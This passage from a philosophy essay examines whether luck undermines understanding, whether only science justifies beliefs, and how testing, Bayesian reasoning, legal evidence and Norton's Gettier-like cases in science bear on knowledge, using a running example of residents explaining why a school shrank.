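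Belkoniene (2022), in *Reassessing Lucky Understanding*, suspects that Fiona's failing has little to do with luck. An experienced firefighter should have thought of the wire, so she may not even be justified in blaming the breaker box. In his revised case, the city has decided to fit every house with new wires that cannot short, and Fiona has installed some of them herself. Unknown to her, Nero's is the only house without them, and the fire has destroyed the evidence of this. Her colleague Carmen knows about the old wires and rules them out with a voltmeter. Fiona could still easily have been wrong, but Belkoniene thinks that she understands the fire as well as Carmen does, because she knows how a shorted wire starts a fire and what a voltmeter would have shown. Carmen knows more about what nearly happened, but Belkoniene's argument depends on the premise that this adds nothing to Carmen's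 understanding of what did happen.

### Luck in one part of a team's research

Most of the examples against Kvanvig involve a single source of information. Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, objects that these examples are persuasive because all the information in them comes from a bad source. He constructs a case without this feature, drawing on the fact that scientists often reach an understanding by working together, and takes it as good evidence that understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

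To adapt the idea to the school, suppose Dev had two colleagues. One collected the rents and pupil numbers honestly, while the other made up the birth figures, which happened to be accurate. Dev grasps how everything fits together, and most of what he relies on is sound. Anyone who thinks Dev understands the explanation but does not know it has to assume that one lucky piece of evidence can spoil his knowledge without affecting his understanding. It is hard to find a piece of evidence that would do this. Knowledge can survive some bad grounds, as it does when Carla misunderstands one parent out of many. If the birth figures matter so little that Dev still understands, he may still know as well. If he needs them to exclude the rival explanation, Khalifa would say that his understanding suffers too.

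### Understanding as an ability

For Alison Hills, understanding why something happened requires what she calls cognitive control over the connection between the explanation and the event. Belkoniene notes that a person can have this control even if their beliefs are true by luck. The argument works if understanding is an ability, because how someone acquired an ability usually makes no difference to whether they have it. A woman who learned to swim from a fraud who had never been in the water can still swim. But understanding why a particular event happened may also require some connection with the event, which Grimm thinks Kvanvig leaves out.

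Boyd argues that the usual examples involve the wrong kind of luck. A person who understands has in mind a structure of connections, so the luck should affect whether those connections hold, not just whether the person picked up the right information. Nero and the Comanche reader were lucky in their information, but once they had it, they could not easily have connected it wrongly, and Boyd thinks they plausibly do understand.

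In Boyd's own example, the luck lies in which house Claudius stops at. Claudius finds every house in his neighbourhood on fire and stops at Nero's. A trustworthy electrician tells him that a faulty breaker box was to blame, and he correctly works out that the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them. Unknown to him, the city has put new breaker boxes in every house but this one. The new boxes also cause fires, but by throwing sparks onto things in the basement. At any other house Claudius would have given the same explanation and been wrong. Boyd concludes that Claudius does not understand why Nero's house burned, because he holds that someone who understands one case can correctly explain every case they take to be similar.

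Belkoniene rejects that premise, arguing that Claudius can explain any fire that really is like Nero's but lacks information about which fires those are. Physicists were once in the same position with crystals. They attributed the sharp patterns that crystals produce when scattering waves to the regular repetition of the atoms. In 1984, researchers reported that a material without such repetition produced sharp patterns too. The discovery narrowed the range of the old explanation, but physicists had not misunderstood ordinary crystals. Belkoniene's reply seems right, and it fits Woodward's view that a generalisation can explain within the range where it holds. A resident who understood that rents had emptied the local school could wrongly suppose the same of a school in the next town and still understand what happened in their own.

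For Belkoniene, a person understands an event if their explanation of it is correct, their evidence makes it reasonable to expect that it is correct, and they grasp how the event depends on its cause. The account depends on these conditions being enough, even if the belief is true by luck. Unlike Kvanvig's account, it excludes Ann, because she has no good evidence. Belkoniene still sees a use for knowledge, because scientists also want to be certain that the explanations they rely on are correct.

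### Whether other people think luck destroys understanding

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on their intuitions about cases. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, reports tests of how other people respond, beginning with an example of Grimm's. A blacksmith likes to swing his hammer at chestnuts just after the heat of the anvil has burst them, so that the hammer only seems to be the cause. The one time an onlooker, Becky, is watching, he swings too early and the hammer bursts the chestnut. Grimm thinks she neither knows nor understands why it burst.

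The researchers recruited 154 American adults online and gave each one of four versions of the story. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed either that Becky knows why the chestnut burst or that she understands why. They rated her about as highly in the lucky version as in an ordinary one. When she had hallucinated the scene and the hallucination happened to match reality, ratings fell to around the middle of the scale. They fell further when her belief was false. Ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any version, or in a second experiment in which 46 people rated both.

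Two later experiments used the Comanche example, with a reader called Rebecca. In one, with 82 participants, she is reaching for an inaccurate history book when somebody else takes it, and she settles for the only accurate one. This luck had no significant effect on ratings of her knowledge or her understanding. In the other, with 98 participants, the author of her book was on powerful drugs and hallucinated everything in it, but every detail happened to be true. Agreement that Rebecca knows why the Comanche were dominant fell significantly, as did agreement that she understands why. A further 107 people had to choose whether she really understood or only thought she did, and those who read about the drugged author split about evenly.

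These results support Grimm's claim that people's judgements of knowledge and understanding go together, though the participants were far more willing than he was to credit Becky with them. Boyd reports that the participants denied her both, but in the lucky version they granted her both. The samples were small, and the researchers acknowledge that finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

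Philosophers may react differently. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, analysed answers from 448 people, some of whom they recruited through philosophy blogs. In one of their stories, a scientist named Kate happens to pick the only instrument on the table that nobody has tampered with, and so learns what caused a chemical reaction. Across the two stories about understanding, the average rating for understanding was 5.51 out of 7 with luck and 5.49 without it. People with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy gave lower ratings with luck for knowledge (4.73 against 5.49) but not for understanding (5.35 against 5.24). Pritchard's view predicts this pattern, but the study found no significant difference in how luck affected trained and untrained people in these stories. The 24 participants who called themselves highly expert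 in epistemology gave lower ratings with luck for both understanding (4.64 against 5.85) and knowledge (3.55 against 5.38), which is closer to what Grimm would expect, but they are too few to settle the matter.

### Does Ben understand why the school shrank?

Ben's luck is intervening, so his case resembles the drugged author's book and Nero's conversation with the partygoer. In the variant where he takes the only honest paper from a pile of invented ones, his case is more like Nero's conversation with the real firefighter. The table is based on the assumption that he has grasped how rents can drive families out.

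| Whose account | Ben reads about an invented survey | Ben reads the only honest paper |
|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Understands | Understands |
| Grimm | Does not understand | Understands if he also knows |
| Pritchard | Does not understand | Understands |
| Khalifa | Understands poorly at best | Understands poorly, unless he can rule out rivals |
| Hills | Understands | Understands |
| Boyd | Does not, if falling births could easily have been the cause | Understands |
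| Belkoniene | Understands | Understands |

Belkoniene's verdict on the invented survey is the least certain entry, because he sets aside the question of whether people can gain understanding from someone who lacks it. He thinks intervening luck always leaves a person with less than full understanding. His reason is that the person has missed a second true explanation, which produced the belief, but there is no second explanation behind Ben's article.

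Grimm has a plausible account of why people are torn about cases like Ben's. He imagines an accurate book about the Comanche created by lightning striking a swamp. Its readers might understand the logic of the story, or how things could depend on one another in some possible tribe, but he does not think they would understand the actual Comanche. Similarly, Ben may understand how rising rents can empty a school, which he could have learned from a novel, without understanding why the school in his own town emptied. Kvanvig could answer that Ben also has a true belief that this happened there. But if the forgery came to light, Ben would have to give up that belief and would keep only his grasp of how that can happen. Dev would keep both, because his case rests on the records.

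## What scientific testing adds and whether justification requires it

Of the four residents, only Dev tested the rent explanation in anything like a scientific way. If only science can justify beliefs about the world, then only his belief is justified, and Carla's is no better justified than Ann's, even though Carla asked the families themselves. Philosophers call this sort of view scientism. The word usually implies excessive trust in science, but a few philosophers have adopted it for their own position.

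### The view that only science gives knowledge

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg accepts the charge of scientism in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay on the National Humanities Center's website. He argues that physics has been so successful in its explanations, predictions and technology that it would be an inexplicable coincidence if it were wrong about the world. He also holds that the physical facts determine all the others. In his view, humans evolved to see motives everywhere, so they want explanations that are stories with plots. Historians supply these stories, but he thinks the stories offer little more than diversion and explanations after the event. He denies that brains contain the beliefs and desires that such stories mention.

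If Rosenberg is right, Carla's explanation is a story about motives that nobody literally had, and Dev would hardly do better. Rosenberg describes human history as a series of arms races in which people keep changing the conditions that others are adapting to, and he thinks social science can't overcome this obstacle, however scientific it tries to be. His view is therefore a poor reason to prefer social research to casual observation, because it implies that neither can explain much.

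Other versions are milder. In *A defense of naturalism—and scientism* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne calls science the only real way to gain knowledge about the world, but he counts as science any use of reason, observation, experiment and independent replication, along with plenty of doubt. In *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (2020), Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues classify such views by whether "science" means only the natural sciences and whether science is the only source of knowledge or just the best one. The table also shows what each version implies about Carla.

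| Version | Example | Can Carla know why the families left? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the natural sciences give knowledge | Rosenberg | No |
| The natural sciences are the best source of knowledge | Peter Atkins, a chemist | Yes |
| Only the sciences, in a broad sense, give knowledge | Coyne | Only if asking the parents counts as science |
| The sciences, in a broad sense, are the best source of knowledge | Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who does not use the label himself | Yes |

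Critics object that the "only" versions of scientism rule themselves out. One such version holds that it is rational to accept a claim only if scientific research justifies it. No research has shown this, and some critics think none could, so accepting it isn't rational by its own standard. The philosopher Jeroen de Ridder concludes that nobody could know scientism to be true, and asks why anyone should assert it.

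Someone who thinks science is merely the best source of knowledge can avoid this objection by defending that opinion with ordinary reasoning. Hietanen and colleagues also defend the view that only science, in a broad sense, gives knowledge. They argue that this view could itself be a scientific hypothesis, which researchers could test by comparing how well scientific and other methods do wherever both apply. Until there is enough of this evidence, they say, a person could adopt scientism only as a working hypothesis. This reply removes the contradiction but makes the view easier to refute. People learn from strangers where the station is and from colleagues what happened at a meeting, and they are usually right. Anyone who thinks reliable methods can give knowledge therefore already has some evidence against the claim that only science does.

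Mizrahi (2025), in *For and Against Scientism*, defends the "best" version by pointing to science's success in explaining, predicting and controlling things. He adds that scientists publish more than scholars in other fields and are cited more often. The first argument is much stronger, because the number of papers in a field is weak evidence of how many of their conclusions are true.

Critics of scientism also point out that scientists depend on their senses and memories, which people trusted long before science existed. Hietanen and colleagues reply that scientists improve on these rough sources by checking repeatedly for mistakes, much as a treatment plant turns sewage into drinking water. They admit that the plant needs some water to start with, and that common sense must have some value for science to build on. But if so, a belief based on careful everyday inquiry can also have some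 justification before scientists test it.

### Whether science has a method of its own

In *Six Signs of Scientism*, Susan Haack (2012) argues that scientists do what any serious inquirer does. A farmer whose crop has spoiled guesses at the cause, works out what else would be true if the guess were right, and checks whether it is. If it isn't, the farmer changes the guess or drops it. Over the centuries scientists have added what Haack, using Francis Bacon's word, calls "helps", such as microscopes, questionnaires, statistics and working arrangements that to some extent reward honesty. Because all serious inquirers use the basic procedure and no single help is common to all the sciences, Haack concludes that there is no method that all scientists use and nobody else does.

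She doesn't think this makes science ordinary. In *Scientism and its Discontents* (2017), she describes scientific inquiry as continuous with everyday inquiry but says it has gone far beyond it. People used foxglove as a remedy long before William Withering described its clinical effects in 1785, and doctors later gave patients digitalis, a drug from the same plant, for heart disease. Carla's conversations could likewise be the beginning of a study like Dev's.

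Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argues that nobody has found a way to separate science from everything else that most philosophers would accept, or that anyone should accept. Aristotle required science to be certain and to explain things by their first causes. For most of the Middle Ages, scholars did not count mathematical astronomy as a science, because astronomers predicted where the planets would be without deriving their motions from such causes. Galileo and Newton gave up the demand for first causes but kept the demand for certainty. By the middle of the nineteenth century, most thinkers had accepted that scientific theories can be wrong, so they tried to distinguish science by its method instead, but they could not agree on what that method was.

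Laudan adds that the line between science and non-science would matter to philosophers only if beliefs on the scientific side were better supported. He noted that many well-founded beliefs are not scientific and that many scientific conjectures are not well founded, according to *Demarcation, Autonomy and Cognitive Authority of Science*, a lecture from the Indian online teaching programme NPTEL.

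Karl Popper made the most famous attempt to draw the line, holding that a theory is scientific only if experience could show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most specialists now think his criterion does not work. Haack points out that Popper first denied that the theory of evolution was scientific and later changed his mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* calls Laudan's paper a "death certificate" for the demarcation problem but says that interest in it has since revived, and Massimo Pigliucci called his reply to Laudan "The Premature Obituary of the Demarcation Problem". Schools and governments need to tell science from its imitations. But Carla's inquiry is neither science nor an imitation of it, so even a successful way of telling them apart might not settle whether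 she is justified.

Paul Feyerabend went further than Laudan. *Against Method* (Feyerabend, 1993) defends the thesis that the events and procedures that make up the sciences have no common structure, and that any rule for doing science would sometimes have done more harm than good. He meant his slogan "anything goes" as the horrified reaction of a rationalist who looks closely at the history of science, not as a principle of his own. He argues that if scientists owe their successes to no uniform procedure, nobody can reject a result merely because it was reached unscientifically.

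That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that all procedures are equally good. Feyerabend compares scientists to architects, whom people can judge only after the building is finished and either stands or falls. Explanations of social events seldom get such a clear test. A false explanation of why a school shrank can remain accepted for decades, so judging it means asking how well the person who proposed it checked it.

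Hoyningen-Huene (2013), in *Systematicity*, argues that scientific knowledge differs from other kinds, especially everyday knowledge, mainly by being more systematic. He does not look for a single method that sets science apart. He uses "science" broadly enough to include history and the other humanities, and compares it with everyday knowledge in nine respects, including how people describe and explain things, defend their claims, criticise one another and try to make their knowledge complete. Wray (2019), in *Systematicity and the continuity thesis*, argues that Hoyningen-Huene ultimately rejects the view that science is just an extension of common sense.

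Dev is more systematic than Carla, because he covered whole districts while she heard from the families who happened to come through her office. But Naomi Oreskes objects in *Systematicity is necessary but not sufficient* that homeopathy, creationism and climate change denial are highly systematic too. Ann could be just as systematic if she kept an indexed file of everything local landlords had done wrong since 1990. The file would make her more confident about the school, but it would not support her explanation any better, because she would have filled it just as easily if falling births had been to blame. Being systematic helps to justify an explanation when it makes mistakes easier to find.

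### What makes a test worth passing

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has good support only if it has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. In one of her examples, someone weighs themselves before and after a trip, using several scales that are accurate for objects of known weight. If none of the scales shows a change, the person has good evidence that they gained no weight, because the scales would have shown a gain.

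Dev's comparison is a fairly severe test, because if rents had nothing to do with the loss of pupils, schools in districts with steep rent rises would probably not have lost more pupils than the others. Listing districts where rents had risen and schools had shrunk would not have been a severe test at all, because a large enough region would contain some such districts whatever the cause.

A severe test resembles a sensitive belief, but sensitivity concerns whether a particular person would still have believed the explanation if it had been false. Severity is a property of the test, so a person can be justified by the result of a severe test that someone else carried out.

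Scientists' tests aren't always severe. Haack describes an epidemiologist who investigated whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. He carefully worked out the statistical significance of his results but did not separate women who took the drug while the baby's limbs were forming from those who took it later. If the drug was dangerous only in the earlier period, including the later group would make the harm harder to detect. His study looked more scientific than Carla's conversations with parents, but this flaw seriously weakened it as a test of whether the drug caused birth defects.

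Testing also helps to rule out rival explanations, as Dev did with the birth figures and Carla did not. Haack thinks that an explanation compatible with anything that might happen explains nothing, so she treats Popper's requirement as a mark of genuine explanation in any field. She also regards willingness to face contrary evidence as the mark of an honest inquirer, whether a historian or a physicist.

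Scientific testing also lets other people check the work. Dev may have miscopied a column of figures or made an assumption without noticing, and someone who repeats his work might find the mistake. His own belief can be justified before anyone does this. But once he publishes his records and calculations, other residents don't have to rely on his word or his competence alone.

Even good research doesn't make an explanation certain. Gorard (2025), in *Difficulties in Making Claims to Knowledge in Social Science*, distinguishes summaries of collected data from claims about unobserved cases and claims about causes. Summaries are the safest. Causal claims usually share the difficulties of the other two and have one more, because researchers can't observe a cause directly. Gorard recommends that social scientists report their findings tentatively.

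### Calculating how much a check is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising confidence in a claim after learning the result of a check. Suppose a resident gives the rent explanation a 25% chance of being true, then checks whether it makes a plausible story. This check is weak because perhaps 80% of true explanations would pass, but so would 60% of false ones.

Among 200 explanations with the same 25% starting chance of being true, 50 would be true and 150 false. The check would pass 40 of the true ones (80%) and 90 of the false ones (60%), so 40 of the 130 that passed would be true. The resident learns very little from a pass, because it raises an explanation's chance of being true only from 25% to about 31%.

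Now suppose that a stricter check also passes 80% of true explanations but only 10% of false ones. It again passes 40 of the true ones, but only 15 of the false ones. Of the 55 that pass, 40 are true, which is 73%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation without the imaginary explanations:

Chance after passing = (starting chance × pass rate if true) ÷ [(starting chance × pass rate if true) + (chance of being false × pass rate if false)]

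If an explanation passes the stricter check, the chance that it is true is (0.25 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.1)], or 0.2 ÷ 0.275, which is again 73%. The same method gives the chance that an explanation is true if it fails the check.

| Check | Pass rate if true | Pass rate if false | Chance after passing | Chance after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 73% | 7% |

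The two checks are equally good at passing true explanations and differ only in how often they pass false ones, which is also what matters for severity. Mayo, however, rejects the further step of assigning a probability to the explanation.

Several weak checks can add up, but it would take eight independent ones to do better than the single strict check. Independence is hard to achieve, because an explanation that sounds plausible to one resident will probably sound plausible to the neighbours for the same reasons.

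The same formula applies whether or not the check is scientific. Carla might ask departing parents an open question about why they are leaving, without mentioning money. If few families with other reasons would bring up the rent, this is a strict check on the claim that rents drove those families out. A researcher's printed questionnaire, analysed with the latest software, is a weak check if "high rent" is the first of three boxes to tick and many people tick the first box out of habit.

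The figures here are invented, and real ones are hard to find. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, blood from a crime scene is type A, and so is the blood of the accused. If half the possible suspects have type A blood, this evidence is twice as likely if the accused is guilty as if they are innocent, so a 50% chance of guilt rises to 67%. But the proportion may differ between the country, the town and the street, and somebody has to decide which group the suspects come from. Reliabilists have a similar problem in choosing a type of process.

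Bayes' rule also doesn't provide a starting figure. A resident who gave the rent explanation only a 5% chance would reach about 30% after the strict check, and someone who gave it no chance would stay at zero whatever the evidence. Haack has a more basic objection to applying the rule in court. She thinks a belief should be judged by how far the evidence warrants it, not by how strongly someone holds it. The rule still helps show why some evidence is worth more than other evidence, even where nobody can supply exact numbers.

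### Choosing the best available explanation

People rarely calculate like this. Psychologists have found that jurors fit the evidence together into stories and compare whole stories. Inference to the best explanation means choosing the explanation that would best account for the evidence and concluding that it is probably true. Detectives and doctors routinely reason this way.

The philosopher Peter Lipton noted that the "best" explanation could mean the likeliest or the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. He thought people often use loveliness as a guide to likelihood. That link needs defending, since Ann presumably finds her theory of landlords lovely because it explains so much.

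Lipton's main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, who wanted to know why many more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward than in another. Anything that affected both wards equally, such as the city's air, could not explain the difference. Semmelweis eventually concluded that medical students were carrying infectious matter from the dissecting room into the worse-affected ward, and deaths fell after he made them disinfect their hands. Dev could use a similar contrast by asking why this school shrank while one in a neighbouring district did not. If births had fallen equally in both places, that could not explain the difference, though it might still have contributed to the loss of pupils.

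The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Comparing explanations shows only which is better supported, and the true one may not be among them. Suppose the evidence makes the rent explanation eight times as probable as the births explanation. The chances could then be 80% for rents, 10% for births and 10% for something nobody has considered, but they could also be 8%, 1% and 91%. Perhaps the council cancelled the bus that brought in a third of the pupils, and nobody thought of it.

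Lipton replied that scientists can compare theories well only if the background beliefs they use are largely true, and that people with largely true background beliefs are unlikely to come up with only false theories. This reply is more convincing for a mature science than for a small town. Carla may know enough about families to judge between the two explanations without knowing anything about bus timetables. The objection also applies to Dev, since he can only test explanations that he or someone else has proposed. He can reduce the danger by asking other people for explanations before he starts, and by checking whether the one he favours accounts for the size of the loss. No form of testing removes the danger entirely, so the objection gives no reason to think that scientific testing is the only way to be justified.

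### Rational, legal and scientific evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, imagines that a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence who runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the crime boss afterwards. Yudkowsky calls the commissioner's word rational evidence, because the commissioner is much more likely to tell you this if it is true than if it is false. A court would not convict on it. Yudkowsky argues that legal systems accept only certain kinds of evidence because commissioners would eventually abuse their power if courts imprisoned everyone they accused.

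Scientific evidence has to meet a different standard. Yudkowsky takes science to be the "publicly reproducible knowledge of humankind", made up of generalisations that anyone can test with new experiments. When he wrote that he was wearing white socks, his readers had good reason to believe him, and he could have testified to it in court, but nobody could verify it by repeating an experiment. He thinks people are also entitled to believe, from writers such as Plutarch, that Alexander the Great existed, but by his definition such historical knowledge is not scientific.

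A reader asked whether Yudkowsky's definition of science would exclude papers about a single supernova. He answered that the data are scientific evidence, because astronomers use them to support generalisations, but that the supernova's occurrence is a historical truth. Haack draws the boundary less sharply, since cosmologists and evolutionary biologists also reconstruct the past. Yudkowsky accepts that his definition is a practical choice, not a discovery about what science really is.

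If his definition is right, the claim that rising rents emptied this particular school can't be scientific knowledge for anyone, including Dev. Only the general pattern Dev found could be. Anyone who accepts the definition and also thinks justification requires scientific knowledge has to say that no explanation of a single past event is justified.

Court cases make it implausible that justifying an explanation requires scientific testing. To win a negligence claim, a person has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The causal claim explains a single event. Nobody can rerun the accident without the carelessness, yet courts reach well-supported conclusions about the cause from witnesses, documents and objects. They sometimes use scientific evidence, but many cases depend on ordinary testimony.

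Courts do test what they hear. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed that the strength of a case depends on how many challenges it survives. In his example, someone finds a man near a burgled house late at night with the stolen object on him, which would normally suggest that he stole it. The defence challenges this inference with evidence that he found the object in the street, and the prosecution may answer with evidence that it could not have been there. Cohen thinks that if the prosecution's case survives every challenge, it has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Critics reply that challenges rarely have such clear outcomes, and that deciding whether the man found the object in the street takes as much judgement as estimating a probability. Even so, a modern trial is better than the short hearing that Socrates described.

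The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts use inference to the best explanation. In a civil case, the side with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, conviction requires a plausible explanation that includes guilt and no plausible explanation that fits innocence. Laudan objected that the prosecution's story can be better than the defence's while both are poor, and that a court should then acquit. Allen and Pardo's criminal standard seems to allow for this, because the prosecution needs more than a better story than the defence's. A court could still convict an innocent person if nobody thought of what really happened. Amalia Amaya suggests requiring whoever decides the case to search diligently for possible explanations.

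Someone who thinks that only science justifies beliefs could reply that a verdict is a decision about what to do, not a belief. Cohen himself held that a court accepts a claim as a basis for action, which a person can do without believing it. This reply is fair for civil cases, where a little better than even odds may be enough. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the defendant was careless and a 70% chance that the carelessness caused the harm. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 42%, even though each is more likely than not. But it's hard to see how a court could be entitled to imprison someone for years for a killing if it had no justification for believing that the person did it.

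Legal rules also exclude evidence that can justify a belief outside court. Under the hearsay rule, a witness generally can't prove a claim by reporting that somebody else made it outside court. Carla could not establish why the families left by repeating what they told her, and the court would need to hear from the parents. Her belief is no less justified, because she heard the reasons from the people concerned and the rule exists for the sake of trials.

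Dev's figures could face a different problem. In a well-known example, a bus injures someone in the dark, and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company has 75% of the buses in town. Most lawyers think this isn't enough to hold the company liable, although the probability is well above even. One explanation is that the belief that the company owned the bus would be insensitive, since the company would still have 75% of the buses if another firm's bus had caused the injury. Dev's evidence would have the same weakness if he had only shown that rising rents usually empty schools elsewhere, like the resident who relied on studies of forty other towns. The town's own birth records and the parents' accounts, however, are evidence about what happened in this case.

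## Correct scientific results reached by faulty methods

Testing an explanation, as Dev did, lowers the risk of being right by accident but does not remove it. In *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases*, Norton (2025) argues that scientists have often reached correct results by faulty methods, and that later scientists celebrate those results. His draft chapter *Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026), written for his book on empiricism, describes seven famous examples.

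### Replacing the narrator and the luck

In Gettier's stories, an all-knowing narrator tells the reader that Smith will get the job. Scientists have no such narrator, so Norton judges earlier results by a later stage of the same science. Chemists today can say which of John Dalton's claims about atoms were right, although later chemists may overrule them.

Norton also needs a substitute for luck. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock is clearly lucky, because they could have looked at any other minute of the day. But nobody can list the discoveries Dalton might have made and work out how lucky he was to make the ones he did. Norton doesn't want to compare possible worlds either, because he suspects, like Baumann, that philosophers can choose the ones that give the verdict they want.

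He looks instead at the results a scientist's methods produced. A case is Gettier-like if the scientist reached a result that later scientists accept, using methods that they find unreliable. Dalton, for example, was right that each chemical element has its own kind of atom and that atoms combine to form compounds. But he assumed that atoms combine in the simplest possible ratios, and so concluded that water has one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, when it has two. He also thought that an atmosphere of heat surrounds every particle of a gas.

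In each case Norton looks for an "unanticipated saving factor", something that made the result correct but that the scientist could not have known about.

### Bradley's stars and Carnot's engines

In 1729 the English astronomer James Bradley reported that stars appear slightly out of place because the Earth is moving, much as rain falling straight down seems to slant towards a person running through it. For a star at right angles to the Earth's motion, the shift in radians is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. The Earth travels at about 30 kilometres per second and light at about 300,000, so the shift is about 0.0001 radians, or 20 seconds of arc.

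Bradley worked this out by adding the two velocities as Newton would have, the way a sailor adds the speed of a boat to that of the current. Einstein's special theory of relativity later implied that this rule is wrong for light. On Newton's rule, the Earth's motion changes the speed at which starlight arrives, but light has the same speed for every observer. Bradley's result still holds because the two rules give almost exactly the same direction for the light. The difference in the angle depends on the square of v/c, the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light. That square is about one part in a hundred million, far too small for Bradley to have noticed.

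By the nineteenth century physicists thought of light as a wave, and it was no longer clear that Bradley's reasoning applied to it. In 1898, before Einstein's theory appeared, the historian Arthur Berry wrote that Bradley would have found his explanation much harder to think of if he had held the more correct view, and that "an erroneous theory led to a most important discovery".

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published a general theory of heat engines in 1824. He concluded that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot source that supplies the heat and the cold sink that receives what the engine discharges. An engine reaches this limit if it is reversible, that is, if it could run equally well backwards. Physicists later built the second law of thermodynamics on these ideas.

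But Carnot believed that heat was a substance, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. On this theory, heat does work by passing from hot to cold, as water turns a mill wheel by falling, and none of it is used up. If an engine took in 100 units of heat and did 30 units of work, Carnot would have expected it to discharge all 100 units into the sink. In fact it would discharge 70, because it turns the other 30 into work.

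Norton thinks Carnot reached correct results for two reasons. His general principles do not depend on the assumptions he got wrong, and one of his mistakes helped him. No engine can run without a cold sink, and Carnot's mistaken theory required one, so his analysis included it from the start. Someone who knew that engines turn heat into work would naturally suppose that a perfect engine turns all of it into work, and would see no reason to include a sink.

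Norton's other examples, besides Dalton, are J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron, Niels Bohr's model of the atom, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Edwin Hubble's law that more distant galaxies recede faster. He says such cases are pervasive in the history of science. His seven cases are celebrated discoveries that he chose from sciences whose history he knows, so they show that faulty methods can lead to major discoveries, but not how often they do.

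Some of the examples also resemble Gettier's cases less closely than others. Norton says that none of the seven successes was pure happenstance. Bohr gave his atoms stable states with separate energies because he had seen the same pattern in the light that real atoms give off. By contrast, the person who invented Ben's survey had no contact with the facts. Newton's rule works for boats and carts, and even for the angle of starlight, so whether Bradley's method was unreliable depends on how broadly we describe it, as in the generality problem. Since his mistake made almost no difference to the angle, he may even have known how large the shift was.

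### Whether scientific knowledge has to be true

Norton draws a larger conclusion in another draft chapter, *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026). Scientists learn about the world only by inductive reasoning from experience, which can make a claim very probable but never certain. If knowledge has to be true, nobody can be completely sure that any particular scientific result is known. Norton thinks a definition of scientific knowledge must allow us to identify at least some examples of it. He would therefore drop the truth requirement and count a claim as scientific knowledge if experience strongly supports it.

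Gettier cases are then no longer puzzling. When good evidence goes wrong, it sometimes leads to a false belief and sometimes to a true one, and Norton thinks the true belief is simply the better outcome.

Most epistemologists would answer that a person can know something without being certain of knowing it. The philosopher Baron Reed accepts that people can know something that could have been false, but he distinguishes this from knowing something that is false, which hardly any philosopher accepts. On this view, astronomers know that the stars shift as Bradley said if this is true and their evidence is good enough, even though they can't rule out every possible mistake. Norton agrees that if knowledge requires truth, people can't always know that they know. He treats this as a reason to drop the truth requirement, but his opponents can accept the point and keep the requirement.

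They can also question Norton's demand for complete assurance. An astronomer with enough evidence to assert that the stars shift also has enough to assert that this is true, because the two assertions amount to the same thing. The astronomer could be wrong about both. Norton seems to require certainty before scientists can use the word "knowledge", though he rightly does not require it for anything else they say.

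His definition also has the awkward consequence that people can know things that are false. If the evidence for caloric was strong in Carnot's time, physicists then knew that heat was an indestructible substance, although it isn't one. Similarly, a resident with honest but misleading evidence about births could know that falling births had emptied the school, even though rents had emptied it. Norton is willing to give up the word "knowledge" and speak only of beliefs that experience supports well. That avoids the problem, but his position then becomes that inquiry can do without the concept of knowledge.

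He quotes Mark Kaplan, who argued that someone already satisfied that a belief is well founded learns nothing more by asking whether it is knowledge. This is true of Ben, who can't tell from his armchair that the survey is invented. But the question matters to a neighbour deciding whether to rely on him, since the neighbour could ring the newspaper to check.

### Astrologers who discover truths

Norton says that scientists care about what someone discovered, not whether the discoverer had knowledge. By contrast, Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge. His main opponents think that science progresses when scientists' beliefs include more truths or come closer to the truth.

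*Scientific Progress, Verisimilitude, and Evidence* (Tambolo, 2011) describes a thought experiment that Bird uses against the view that scientific progress doesn't require justification. A scientific community forms its beliefs by a hopeless method, such as astrology, and has no other evidence for them, but by sheer luck they are all true. Then a researcher realises that the method is flawed and persuades everyone to adopt a reliable one, and they abandon the old beliefs. Bird thinks the community starts to make progress only then, whereas his opponents seem to have to say that it had been progressing all along.

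Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, adds a variation on a real episode. The French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. There are no such rays, and Blondlot and the colleagues who agreed with him had deceived themselves, partly out of patriotism. Bird says that even if rays matching Blondlot's description had happened to exist, French physics would not have progressed when physicists accepted them, or gone backwards when they gave them up.

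Tambolo replies by distinguishing real progress from estimated progress. Scientists make real progress when their theories get closer to the truth, whether or not anyone can tell, and estimated progress when the evidence indicates that they have got closer. Bird's astrologers make real progress but not estimated progress. This explains why it seems wrong to praise them, since they have no reason to think they have achieved anything. It also means that a community could make great real progress by consulting horoscopes, which Bird finds unacceptable.

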